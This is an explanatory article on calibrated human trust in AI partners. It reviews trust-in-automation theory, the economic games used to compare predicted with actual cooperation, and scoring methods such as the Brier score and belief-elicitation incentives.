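# Calibrated trust in AI teammates: predicted and actual cooperation compared

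## What it means to trust an AI partner the right amount

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the trusted party can and will do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers first applied it to autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. They now also apply it to AI partners. An AI partner is any artificial agent that a person plays or works with, from a program that copies the choices of earlier human players to a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person often needs to know whether such a partner will cooperate, and their trust is calibrated when they expect about as much cooperation as it gives. Researchers can check this fairly directly by asking people for a prediction and comparing it with what the partner then does.

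Much of the vocabulary comes from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of several decades of research on how people trust machines and each other. Lee and See describe how the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost some of the benefit. Lee and See call these two failures misuse and disuse, terms they take from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation too much, typically in conditions its designers never meant it for, while disuse is relying on it too little and so giving up help it could have provided. Lee and See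 admit that this contrast is a simplification, since people often rely on a system only to a degree.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent, or who is already sure of the result, has no need to trust it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) applies this definition to robot teammates and identifies two elements: the robot's goals must match the person's, and the person takes a risk by handing over the task.

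Earlier authors had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See separate these meanings using Ajzen and Fishbein's model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, while reliance, which means using the system or leaving a decision to it, is a behaviour.

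Whether people rely on a machine depends on more than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to set it up. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. A researcher therefore cannot conclude that someone distrusts a machine just because they turn down its help.

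Trustworthiness is a separate concept. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, makes the usual distinction that trust is a psychological state of the user, while trustworthiness consists of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. Trustworthiness can be hard to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that users may misperceive how trustworthy a system is, and that an interface may not show everything the system can do.

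According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way. A typical experiment varies how trustworthy an AI tool is and counts how often people follow its advice. This may do little harm when the AI only gives advice, since people who believe the advice is right usually have every reason to take it. But it is a poor measure of trust in a partner whose interests differ from the person's own. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithm exploitation* that expecting the other side to cooperate is necessary for people to cooperate but often not sufficient. Someone can be quite sure that a partner will cooperate and see a chance to take advantage of it. To find out whether trust is calibrated in such a setting, experimenters have to ask people what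 they expect the partner to do, separately from recording what they choose to do themselves.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the most familiar of the three ways Lee and See describe the fit between trust and trustworthiness. It is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. They plot trust against capability, with good calibration along the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is what they call distrust, which can lead to disuse. Later papers often use "undertrust" instead, as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) does. If an AI partner cooperates in eight rounds out of ten, a person who expects eight is well calibrated, one who expects ten overestimates the partner, and one who expects five underestimates it.

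Resolution is how far trust changes when trustworthiness changes. Suppose one AI partner cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, another cooperates in three, and a person expects six from each. The prediction is three rounds too low for the first partner and three too high for the second, so the average error is zero even though the person has failed to tell the good partner from the bad one. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports a stricter standard from the automation literature, under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A person who expects six rounds of cooperation from everybody would not meet this standard even with a partner that cooperates in six, because the prediction would be right only by luck.

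Specificity concerns what trust attaches to, which can be one function of a system or the system as a whole. An AI partner might pass on information reliably and still keep the larger share of any winnings. A person whose trust has high functional specificity would rely on it for information but not for a fair split of the money. There is decent evidence that people make this kind of distinction with industrial machinery. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Specificity also applies to time. If a partner cooperates in every round except the last, a person whose trust has low temporal specificity will rely on a good overall impression in the last round and lose by it. Lee and See compare poor temporal specificity to a time delay, which makes reliance unstable because trust lags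 behind changes in capability.

Calibrating trust well is different from being a trusting person. Some people trust more readily than others by temperament, and findings cited by Lee and See suggest that this doesn't make them easier to fool. People with a high propensity to trust predicted other people's trustworthiness better than people with a low one. In a study of automation whose reliability stayed constant, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, which would be a matter of resolution, but they say this needs further investigation.

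The link from trust to misuse and disuse is looser than it appears in the graph, because reliance also depends on time, effort and self-confidence. Still, both failures have counterparts with AI partners. A person who overestimates a partner's cooperation may cooperate and get nothing back, while a person who underestimates it may hold back and miss a gain for both. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, although some argue that an exact match is not always the best target.

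### Performance, process and purpose

Adapting earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, Lee and See identify three grounds for deciding how far to trust a machine: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and ability at the task. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether people are using it for that. A pilot might judge an autopilot by how well it has flown so far, by an understanding of its control rules, or by knowing that its makers designed it for level cruising and not for landing in a crosswind. The three grounds correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that a well-known 1995 review by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified as the basis of trust between people.

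Predicting whether an AI will cooperate depends mainly on knowing its purpose. In the simplest economic games, cooperating takes no skill because the partner only picks one of two options. Knowing that an AI plays chess brilliantly or writes good code therefore barely helps a person guess which option it will pick. It would help to know whether the AI is trying to earn as many points as possible for itself, raise the joint total, or act as a typical human would. If the game lasts only one round, the person also has no record of the AI's past choices, which is the kind of performance evidence that does bear on cooperation.

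The experimenters' instructions therefore matter a great deal. Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) told participants that how the AI made decisions was unknown and that it was motivated to maximise its own points. Both studies describe what they measure as trust or cooperation with an AI, but they give participants nearly opposite information about its purpose. A participant who believed the second description would have good reason to expect nothing in return. Comparing the two studies' results as if "the AI" were the same partner in both would be a mistake.

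Performance matters more when a game runs over many rounds, but part of its value is still as evidence of the partner's aims. Two partners may each have cooperated nine times in a row, one because it was programmed always to cooperate and the other because cooperating has so far kept the person cooperating too. Despite their identical records, a person should expect different things from them in the final round. Lee and See allow for this kind of inference from performance to process and purpose, and for inference in the other direction. They also cite research on close relationships suggesting that trust is less fragile when it rests on an understanding of the other's motives than on reliability alone.

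Lee and See acknowledge that the purpose heading fits machines awkwardly because, they argue, automation has no intentions of its own. It embodies its designers' intentions, and people may attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated and begins, for instance, to speak. Some AI partners in experiments have no motive for participants to discover. Karpus and colleagues, for example, first recorded how often human players cooperated in each role, then had the AI cooperate with the same probability. The correct prediction about such a program is how often people cooperate in that game, but participants would naturally try to predict its behavior by wondering what it wants.

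People also tend to form beliefs about a machine's purpose early. Between people, trust often starts from observed reliability and only later becomes something like faith. In a 1996 study that Lee and See discuss, Muir and Moray found the reverse order with automation. Operators who had read a description of what a system was for trusted its purpose highly before they had seen much of it in use. A participant who reads half a page of instructions about an AI player and then has to predict its first move is in much the same position.

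### How a wrong belief can last

Lee and See explain why experience may fail to correct bad predictions. In their model, trust affects reliance, reliance determines what the person gets to observe, and those observations feed back into trust. A person who does not trust a system probably will not use it, so they learn little about what it can do and have no reason to trust it more, however good it is.

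The feedback between trust and use is stronger for some systems than for others. When a system highlights possible targets on a screen, operators can see how well it works even if they ignore it and look at the raw picture. When a system runs a pump, operators can see how well it works only by handing over control. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust in automatic controllers failed to recover fully in some experiments after the controllers became more reliable. The operators had gone back to manual control and could no longer notice the improvement. Small differences in initial trust can also grow. Of two operators who start with nearly the same trust, one switches the system on, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other keeps to manual control and may trust it less over time.

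Too much trust can also sustain itself. People check a system less often when they trust it highly, so they miss some of its occasional faults, and their trust keeps rising.

Even when people do keep watching, they adjust gradually. Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation described the changes in operators' trust well, and their time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in patterns of reliance. The simplest equation of that type is

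$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau}$$

where $T$ is the person's trust, $C$ is the level that the system's present behaviour warrants, and $\tau$ is a time constant that sets how fast the gap between them closes. After a sudden fault, trust moves quickly at first and then more and more slowly towards its new level. A large $\tau$ amounts to low temporal specificity. The equation assumes, though, that evidence about $C$ keeps arriving. For a person who has stopped using the system it does not, and $T$ can stay where it is indefinitely.

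Distrust can sustain itself, because people remember being hurt by misplaced trust, while those who refuse to trust never learn that the other person would have honoured it. The clearest demonstration involves people judging other people. In *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010), participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated the strangers' trustworthiness overall, even when paid for accurate estimates. Some then received feedback only about the strangers they had trusted, as usually happens in life. Others received feedback about every stranger and became less cynical than both the first group and people who got no feedback. This suggests that one-sided experience sustains at least some of the underestimation. The mechanism does not depend on the stranger being human, although the experiment did not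 test machines.

### The three games

Research on automation has mostly treated trust as running one way, from the person to the machine. Lee and See (2004) thought this reasonable because two people are each aware of the other's behaviour and intentions, while a person and a machine lack that symmetry. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) challenges this assumption for robots, arguing that people's trust may also respond to the trust a robot shows in them. Economic games suit this question because each player's earnings depend on what both sides do, and experimenters can count how often players cooperate.

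In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. The version that Karpus and colleagues used has these payoffs, in points worth two US cents each, with the person's own payoff first:

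| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **Person defects** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

With these payoffs, defecting earns the person 30 points more whatever the partner does (100 instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if it defects). The temptation to defect therefore doesn't depend on what the person expects the partner to do. If both players reason this way, they get 30 each when they could have had 70. People who cooperate anyway must care about something besides their own points, such as fairness or the other player's welfare. They must also accept being vulnerable to the other's defection, which is why *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) treats mutual trust as the way to the better outcome. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, give an everyday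 example in which two cars approach a stretch of road narrowed by a broken-down truck. Both can get through if both slow down, but each driver would rather push on while the other gives way. If both push on, both have to brake and stop.

The trust game is played in turns. In the version by Karpus and colleagues, the first player can end the game at once, which leaves both players with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then cooperate, which gives each player 70 points, or defect, which gives the second player 100 and the first player nothing. In this game, the first player's best choice depends on what they expect the second player to do. If the second player cooperates with probability $p$, passing the decision on earns the first player $70p$ points on average, which is more than the certain 30 when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. The second player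 doesn't have to predict anything, because the first player has already cooperated by then.

Many experiments use an older form of the trust game, which goes back to Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, and in which players divide sums of money. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* has a typical set-up with an AI as the second player. The person starts with 100 points and sends the AI some amount $x$. The experimenters triple it, so the AI receives $3x$, and the AI returns any amount $y$ between nothing and all of it. The person finishes with

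$$(100 - x) + y$$

A person gains by sending points if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives. EconPort (2006), an online resource for teaching experimental economics, describes a variant in which both players start with $10. If the first player sends everything, the second holds $40, and any return from $10 to $30 leaves neither player worse off than at the start. Experimenters commonly call the amount sent a measure of trust. In Lee and See's terms it is closer to reliance, since people who expect the same return might send a lot out of generosity or very little out of dislike of risk.

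The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, four players receive 100 tokens each in every round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally among all four, whatever each of them gave. A player who contributes $g$ tokens to a pool that totals $G$ therefore ends the round with

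$$100 - g + \frac{1.5\,G}{4}$$

Each token in the pool creates half a token of new value for the group but returns only 0.375 of a token to the player who gave it. Each player ends the round with 150 tokens if everybody contributes everything, and with 100 if nobody contributes. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 212.5 tokens and the others with 112.5 each. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a purely selfish player should give nothing, whatever the others do.

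The games also differ in what players can learn about their partner, which affects how long a wrong belief can last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can work out the partner's move from their own payoff, even after defecting. In the trust game, a first player who ends the game at once learns nothing about what the second would have done, so the rules create the trap that Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe. The public goods game can also hide what the partner did. Mutzner and colleagues placed one computer-controlled player among three people and showed participants only the group's total contribution, so nobody could tell how much the computer had contributed.

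### Why an opponent is only a partial stand-in for a teammate

The biggest difference between a game opponent and an AI teammate is that the games build in a conflict of interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side can gain 30 points by letting a cooperative partner down, whereas a navigation aid or a coding assistant normally gains nothing by failing its user. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues explicitly set aside the case of people using AI tools for their own ends, where there is no such conflict. They study automated agents that somebody else is using, such as another person's automated car that a cyclist meets in busy traffic.

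Teammates can also fail in ways that game opponents cannot. An AI teammate may have the right goal and still misread an image, lose track of the plan or give a confident wrong answer. To predict such failures, a person needs evidence of how well the AI performs and how it works through a task, which the simplest games deliberately remove. Someone who is very good at predicting whether an AI will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore still be very bad at judging when to accept its diagnosis of a faulty engine.

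In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and John Lee (2021) argue that more capable automation and flatter organisations call for a new framing of trust, and that work on calibration has neglected cooperation. Chiou and Jessica Lee develop the point for teams in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. Older research assumed a human supervisor who watches over a machine and decides when to step in. In a team, the two depend on each other, and a good partner has to be responsive, by which they mean able to anticipate what the other needs and provide it at a useful moment. A fast answer can be a bad one if it interrupts. Two players who each press one button without communicating have no chance to show this responsiveness.

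Purpose still matters in teams. Among other criteria for a responsive machine, Chiou and Jessica Lee propose that it should put the shared goal, for instance the commander's, ahead of what its human partner wants at that moment when the two conflict. A person working with such a machine would need to predict when it will decline to help, which depends on its aims.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues also used a game that is closer to teamwork, called the Stag Hunt. If both players cooperate, each earns 100 points. A player who defects earns 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. Neither player can score more by betraying a cooperative partner, but a person who cares only about points should still cooperate only if the partner seems more likely than not to do the same.

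## How predicted cooperation is compared with actual cooperation

To compare predicted with actual cooperation, an experimenter decides which act counts as cooperation, asks the person what the partner will do, records what the partner does, and subtracts the actual figure from the predicted one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the simplest trust game, the cooperative act is one of two options. In games with sums of money, the question also has to specify the amount sent, because the same predicted sum can mean different rates of return. Suppose a person sends an AI 50 points, the experimenters triple them, and the AI returns 60 of the 150 it receives, or 40%. Someone who predicted "60 points" while imagining that they would send all 100 of their points was predicting a return of 60 out of 300, or only 20%.

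An AI partner's actual cooperation can also mean either the rate it was programmed to follow or the moves the program happened to draw. In the trust game of Karpus and colleagues, the AI was programmed to copy the human rate of cooperation, which was 74% for American first players. With 100 participants, chance will often push the drawn rate four or five points away from 74%. The programmed rate is the fairer standard for judging what people believe about the AI, but scoring forecasts round by round requires the drawn moves. A large language model usually has no programmed rate, so the experimenter has to estimate its rate of cooperation by running the game many times.

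### Mean error, absolute error and the Brier score

Take an AI partner that cooperates in eight rounds out of ten, and a person who forecasts each move as a probability. Let $f_i$ be the forecast for round $i$ and $x_i$ the AI's move, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Over $n$ rounds, the mean prediction error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - x_i)$$

A positive value means that the person over-estimated the partner's cooperation, and a negative value means under-estimation. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. To stop this, researchers can drop the signs before averaging, which gives the mean absolute error, or square each error, which gives the Brier score:

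$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f_i - x_i| \qquad \text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - x_i)^2$$

Glenn Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts in 1950. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Three people who face the same AI might do as follows:

| | Forecasts | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
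|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person A** | always 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| **Person B** | 0.9 before each cooperation, 0.4 before each defection | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| **Person C** | always 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Person A underestimates the AI's cooperation. Persons B and C both have a mean error of zero. C gets the AI's overall cooperation rate exactly right but doesn't distinguish the rounds in which it cooperates from those in which it defects, so C is calibrated but shows no resolution. B distinguishes the two kinds of round every time, but B's forecasts are 0.1 too low in eight rounds and 0.4 too high in the other two, so the errors cancel out.

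Statisticians can split the Brier score into parts that make this plain:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the partner's overall rate of cooperation. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the partner's rate of cooperation on the occasions when the person gave that forecast. Resolution is the average squared distance between those cooperation rates and the overall rate. The last term, 0.16 in this example, depends only on the partner. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.16 for C, 0.04 − 0 + 0.16 for A, and 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.16 for B. A and B are therefore equally miscalibrated on this measure, and B's advantage over A comes entirely from resolution.

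It would be unfair to blame C for this without knowing how the AI works. B's forecasts are possible only if the defections can be predicted, for instance because the AI always defects in the last two rounds. If the AI chooses each move at random, with a 0.8 probability of cooperating, nobody can expect to do better than C.

Mean absolute error can favor a forecaster who overestimates the AI. Someone who forecast certain cooperation in all ten rounds would overestimate the AI's cooperation rate by 0.2, but their mean absolute error would be 0.20, which is better than C's 0.32. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at 0.16 for C and 0.20 for the forecaster who is always certain.

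Absolute errors are still useful when people play only once, as in many of the experiments, and the researcher knows the partner's cooperation rate. If half the participants expect a rate of 0.6 from an AI that cooperates at a rate of 0.8, and the other half expect 1.0, their errors cancel out and the mean error is zero. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between each person's forecast and the known rate, is 0.2.

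### The trap in yes-or-no predictions

Many experimenters ask people to predict whether the partner will cooperate, yes or no, instead of asking for a probability. They then compare the share of people who said yes with the share of partners who cooperated, although the two shares aren't directly comparable.

Suppose an AI cooperates 74% of the time and everyone, knowing this, predicts the likelier outcome. Then 100% of people predict cooperation, an apparent over-estimate of 26 percentage points, though nobody has misjudged the AI. In a starker example from Manski's (1989) *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the true chance of an event is 51% for every respondent, so all of them should answer yes, and almost half will turn out wrong. Manski was writing about surveys that ask whether people expect to have a child or a job, but he notes that the argument applies to any yes-or-no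 prediction.

He also works out how much such answers can reveal. If a share $q$ of people say yes, and each of them names whichever outcome really is likelier given what they know, then the actual rate must lie between

$$\frac{q}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+q}{2}$$

The lower limit comes from assuming that the event has a 50% chance for those who said yes and no chance for those who said no. The upper limit comes from assuming that it is certain for those who said yes and has a 50% chance for those who said no. The range is always 50 points wide, so a yes-or-no question can reveal only large errors.

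In the study by Karpus and colleagues, 83% of the American second players who faced an AI predicted that it would cooperate, and it was programmed to cooperate 74% of the time. The nine-point gap does not show that they over-estimated the AI. By Manski's limits, the average probability of cooperation they had in mind could be anywhere from 41.5% to 91.5%, a range that includes 74%. Those who predicted cooperation may have had any probability from 50% to 100% in mind. Only the 17% who predicted defection gave answers that show a definite error, and they under-estimated the AI.

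Manski's remedy is to ask for probabilities, which survey researchers at the time rarely did because they doubted that people could answer sensibly. He found it unclear whether any evidence supported that doubt. Karpus and colleagues kept the binary prediction but added a confidence rating from 50%, labelled as a random guess, to 100%, labelled as certain. A researcher can read "cooperate, 80% sure" as a forecast of 0.8 and "defect, 80% sure" as 0.2. This recovers much of what the binary answer leaves out, provided that participants treat the ratings as probabilities and not as a vague expression of how sure they feel.

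A yes-or-no question can still show that two groups have different expectations, for example if far more people predict cooperation from a human than from an AI that cooperates at the same rate. But the answers don't show which group's predictions are more accurate.

Questions about amounts avoid this problem because the answer is in the same units as the outcome. After the games had ended, Mutzner and colleagues asked the members of their mixed groups what they believed the others had contributed. The median answer was 40.8 tokens, and the actual median was 41.0. But participants had already seen the group's total round after round, so the close agreement is evidence that they kept track of what happened and only weak evidence of what they had expected beforehand.

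### Paying people to predict accurately

Experimental economists tend to distrust answers from people who have no financial incentive to be accurate. A common remedy is the quadratic scoring rule, which pays participants according to the squared error of their forecasts. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) used this rule in a study without AI players. Laypeople predicted how well groups would do in 20 experiments once players could punish each other, and could earn up to 50 cents for each accurate prediction. Experts made the same predictions without pay. The median expert spent 29 seconds on each prediction and the median layperson 28, so the payment does not seem to have made laypeople spend longer.

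Squaring the error matters because it makes honesty the best policy, at least on average. Someone who believes that a partner will cooperate with probability $p$, and reports $f$, expects a squared error of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $f$ is $2(f-p)$, which is zero when $f = p$, so the expected error is smallest when the person reports what they believe. Suppose the payment is 50 cents minus 50 cents times the squared error, and the person believes the chance of cooperation is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 earns 42 cents on average, while reporting 1 earns 40. If the payment used the absolute error instead, reporting 0.8 would earn 34 cents on average and reporting 1 would earn 40, so participants would have a reason to exaggerate.

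Two cents is a small reward for honesty, and the rule can also discourage honest reports from people who dislike risk. An honest report of 0.8 pays 48 cents if the partner cooperates and 18 if it defects, while a report of 0.5 pays 37.5 cents either way, so a cautious person may report something nearer to 0.5. Economists devised the binarized scoring rule to deal with this. It pays in chances to win a fixed prize, so reporting 0.5 no longer guarantees a payment. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that participants who received information about the rule's incentives gave less truthful reports, which shifted systematically towards the centre of the scale.

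When people's reported predictions drift towards 0.5, they appear to underestimate partners that usually cooperate and overestimate partners that usually defect. If people predict a cooperation rate of 0.65 for an AI whose actual rate is 0.8, they may have mistaken beliefs, or they may only be reporting cautiously.

Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to elicit beliefs, conclude that simply asking people, without paying for accuracy, seems to work about as well as complicated payment schemes. Among payment schemes, they prefer simple ones. For example, an experimenter can ask in how many of ten rounds the partner will cooperate and pay a fixed prize for the exact number, or for a guess within one of it. Participants understand this immediately, without a formula. But with many rounds, an exact guess becomes so unlikely that people may stop trying,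 and a prize for near misses can tempt them to report something other than their best guess if they think the possible outcomes are lopsided. Charness and colleagues' preference is based on conjecture, since they found very little research comparing simple payment schemes with unpaid questions.

### Before or after the person's own choice

If experimenters ask for predictions only after the choice, some answers may be excuses, because a person who has just defected has a motive to say that the partner was going to defect anyway. Such excuses would make people seem to underestimate AI partners more than they do. They would also make exploitation look rarer, because exploiting a partner means defecting after seeing it cooperate or while expecting it to. But asking before the choice may change the choice itself. In the studies of public goods games that Charness and colleagues review, one experimenter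 found that paid belief questions lowered contributions, another team found that they raised them, and a third found no difference.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, and for first players in the trust game, Karpus and colleagues had half of the participants predict before choosing and the other half choose before predicting. Nobody saw the outcome until they had done both. Second players in the trust game always predicted first, since they would learn the first player's move before making their own.

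Paying players for accurate predictions also creates a problem economists call hedging. A player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets nothing if the partner defects, but can insure against this by predicting defection and collecting the accuracy bonus. Paying for only the game or only the prediction, chosen at random, is a fairly effective precaution. Karpus and colleagues tied the bonus only to points earned in the game, so players had nothing to hedge but also no financial reason to think hard about their predictions.

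### Prediction errors, over-cooperation and exploitation

Experimenters could avoid all these problems if they could read people's expectations off their choices. They can't, because people do not reliably act on what they expect. In several experiments that Charness and colleagues review, participants made the choice that would earn them most, given their own stated beliefs, only about 60% to 80% of the time. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the inference is weaker still, since defection earns more points whatever the partner does. The same choice can follow from opposite expectations:

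| | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects the partner to cooperate** | Returns the cooperation they expect | Exploits the partner |
| **Expects the partner to defect** | Cooperates without expecting a return | Protects themselves |

A person in any of these four cells may have predicted correctly or incorrectly, depending on what the partner then does. Someone who defects because they expect an AI to cooperate, and is right, has exploited the AI but made no prediction error.

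A person over-cooperates when they cooperate more often than the AI over many rounds. Suppose the AI cooperates in three rounds out of ten and the person cooperates in eight, which is over-cooperation by five rounds. If the person predicted that the AI would cooperate in eight rounds, they also overestimated it by five, and better information might change their behaviour. If they correctly predicted three, something else must explain their choices, perhaps generosity or a hope of getting the AI to cooperate more. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases if they record only choices.

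### Who receives the machine's payoff

People's choices also depend on what happens to the points the machine wins, which experimenters often leave out of the instructions. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 behavioural studies with machine players. In 132 of them, participants learned nothing about the machine's earnings. In the other 28, the money went to the machine itself (14 studies), an uninvolved person (seven), nobody (five) or the programmer (two).

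They then tested these arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States. Some participants played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other simply receives a share. Others were second movers in a game where the first player could hand them the decision. In both games participants picked between two divisions of the money in each of 30 rounds. These were the rates at which they picked the unselfish one:

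| Partner and recipient of its payoff | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|
| Human partner | 29.9% |
| Machine, payoff to an uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| Machine, payoff to the programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information about the payoff | 14.5% |
| Machine, payoff stays with the machine | 13.4% |
| Machine, payoff to nobody | 9.4% |

In the dictator game, the recipient makes no decision, so differences in predicted cooperation cannot explain why people gave less to some machines than to others. Von Schenk and colleagues estimated that participants who were ahead would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's payoff by a pound. For a machine partner, they would give up about 31 pence if a human benefited from its earnings, and practically nothing if no human did or if they weren't told. Reciprocity followed the same pattern and disappeared when participants knew of no human beneficiary.

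The instructions may therefore account for part of the measured machine penalty, which is the lower cooperation that people show towards machines than towards humans in the same position. When Karpus and colleagues introduced their AI to participants, they mentioned points that it could earn but no person who would receive them. Participants might have treated the AI more generously if a human had stood to gain. Two studies with different arrangements for the machine's earnings could also report different penalties, even if their participants expected the same behaviour from the machine.

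After playing, 41.9% of the participants who had not been told who received the machine's money wrote that nobody did, which is the belief that best excuses selfishness. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, only 18.2% thought so. This is direct evidence that people with something to justify report different beliefs from people without, although the beliefs are about where money goes and not about what a partner will do. The comparison doesn't show whether players had convinced themselves before choosing or found the excuse afterwards.

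### A simple rule for learning from surprises

In a repeated game the prediction changes as the person sees what the partner does. The simplest model, which psychologists call the delta rule, has the person move a fixed part of the way towards each new observation:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(x - b_{\text{old}})$$

Here $b$ is the believed probability of cooperation, $x$ is the partner's latest move (1 if it cooperated, 0 if not), the term in brackets is the surprise, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The equation is a round-by-round version of the one Lee and See suggest in their review for trust in machines. For example, a person might start with a belief of 0.4, learn at a rate of 0.2, and play with an AI that always cooperates. The surprise in round one is 0.6, so the belief rises by 0.12 to 0.52. Over the next four rounds it rises to 0.62, 0.69, 0.75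 and 0.80.

Such a person closes two thirds of the original gap in five rounds, but the mean error over the whole game does not show this improvement. The forecasts before each of the five rounds average about 0.60, so the mean prediction error is −0.40, but the error at the end is −0.20. Experimenters who want to know whether people learn need a prediction in every round, or at least one early and one late.

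A high learning rate does not always improve predictions. At a rate of 1, the person expects the partner to repeat its last move, which works well if the partner has permanently changed its strategy. Against an AI that cooperates at random 80% of the time, this gives an average Brier score of 0.32, twice the score Person C gets by always predicting 0.8.

People may also learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. In their survey of 96 studies, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) report that trust tends to fall more steeply when a system gets worse than it rises when a system improves. If a person had a learning rate of 0.2 after cooperation and 0.4 after defection, their belief about an AI that cooperates at a rate of 0.8 would eventually fluctuate around 0.67, and they would keep underestimating it however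 many rounds they played.

### What trust questionnaires miss

Researchers often measure trust in automation with a questionnaire. Of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, 16 used the well-known Trust in Automation Scale by Jian and co-workers, and many others used different scales or a single question. Only two used a trust game. The main problem with questionnaires is that they measure trust on a different scale from the system's capability, so the two can't be meaningfully compared. If somebody scores 5 out of 7 for trust in a system that is right 80% of the time, the score doesn't show whether they trust it too much or too little.

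According to the survey, researchers have got around this in three ways. The most common is to compare groups and count trust as calibrated if people rate a reliable system higher than an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this cannot reveal over-trust or under-trust, since people might rank the two systems correctly and still trust both far too much. Some researchers instead calculate the correlation between trust and capability. This is closer to measuring resolution, but it still doesn't show whether trust is too high or too low. A person who expected cooperation rates of 0.2 and 0.5 from two AIs whose actual rates were 0.6 and 0.9 would show a perfect correlation but underestimate both by 0.4.

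Eighteen papers measured how far people's reliance departed from the ideal. One of them let participants delegate images to an automated aid that looked for dangerous vehicles, and compared the number they delegated with the number a well-calibrated person would. Delegating 18 images might count as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust. This comparison shows whether people relied on the aid too much or too little, but people also delegate to reduce their work, not only because they trust the aid.

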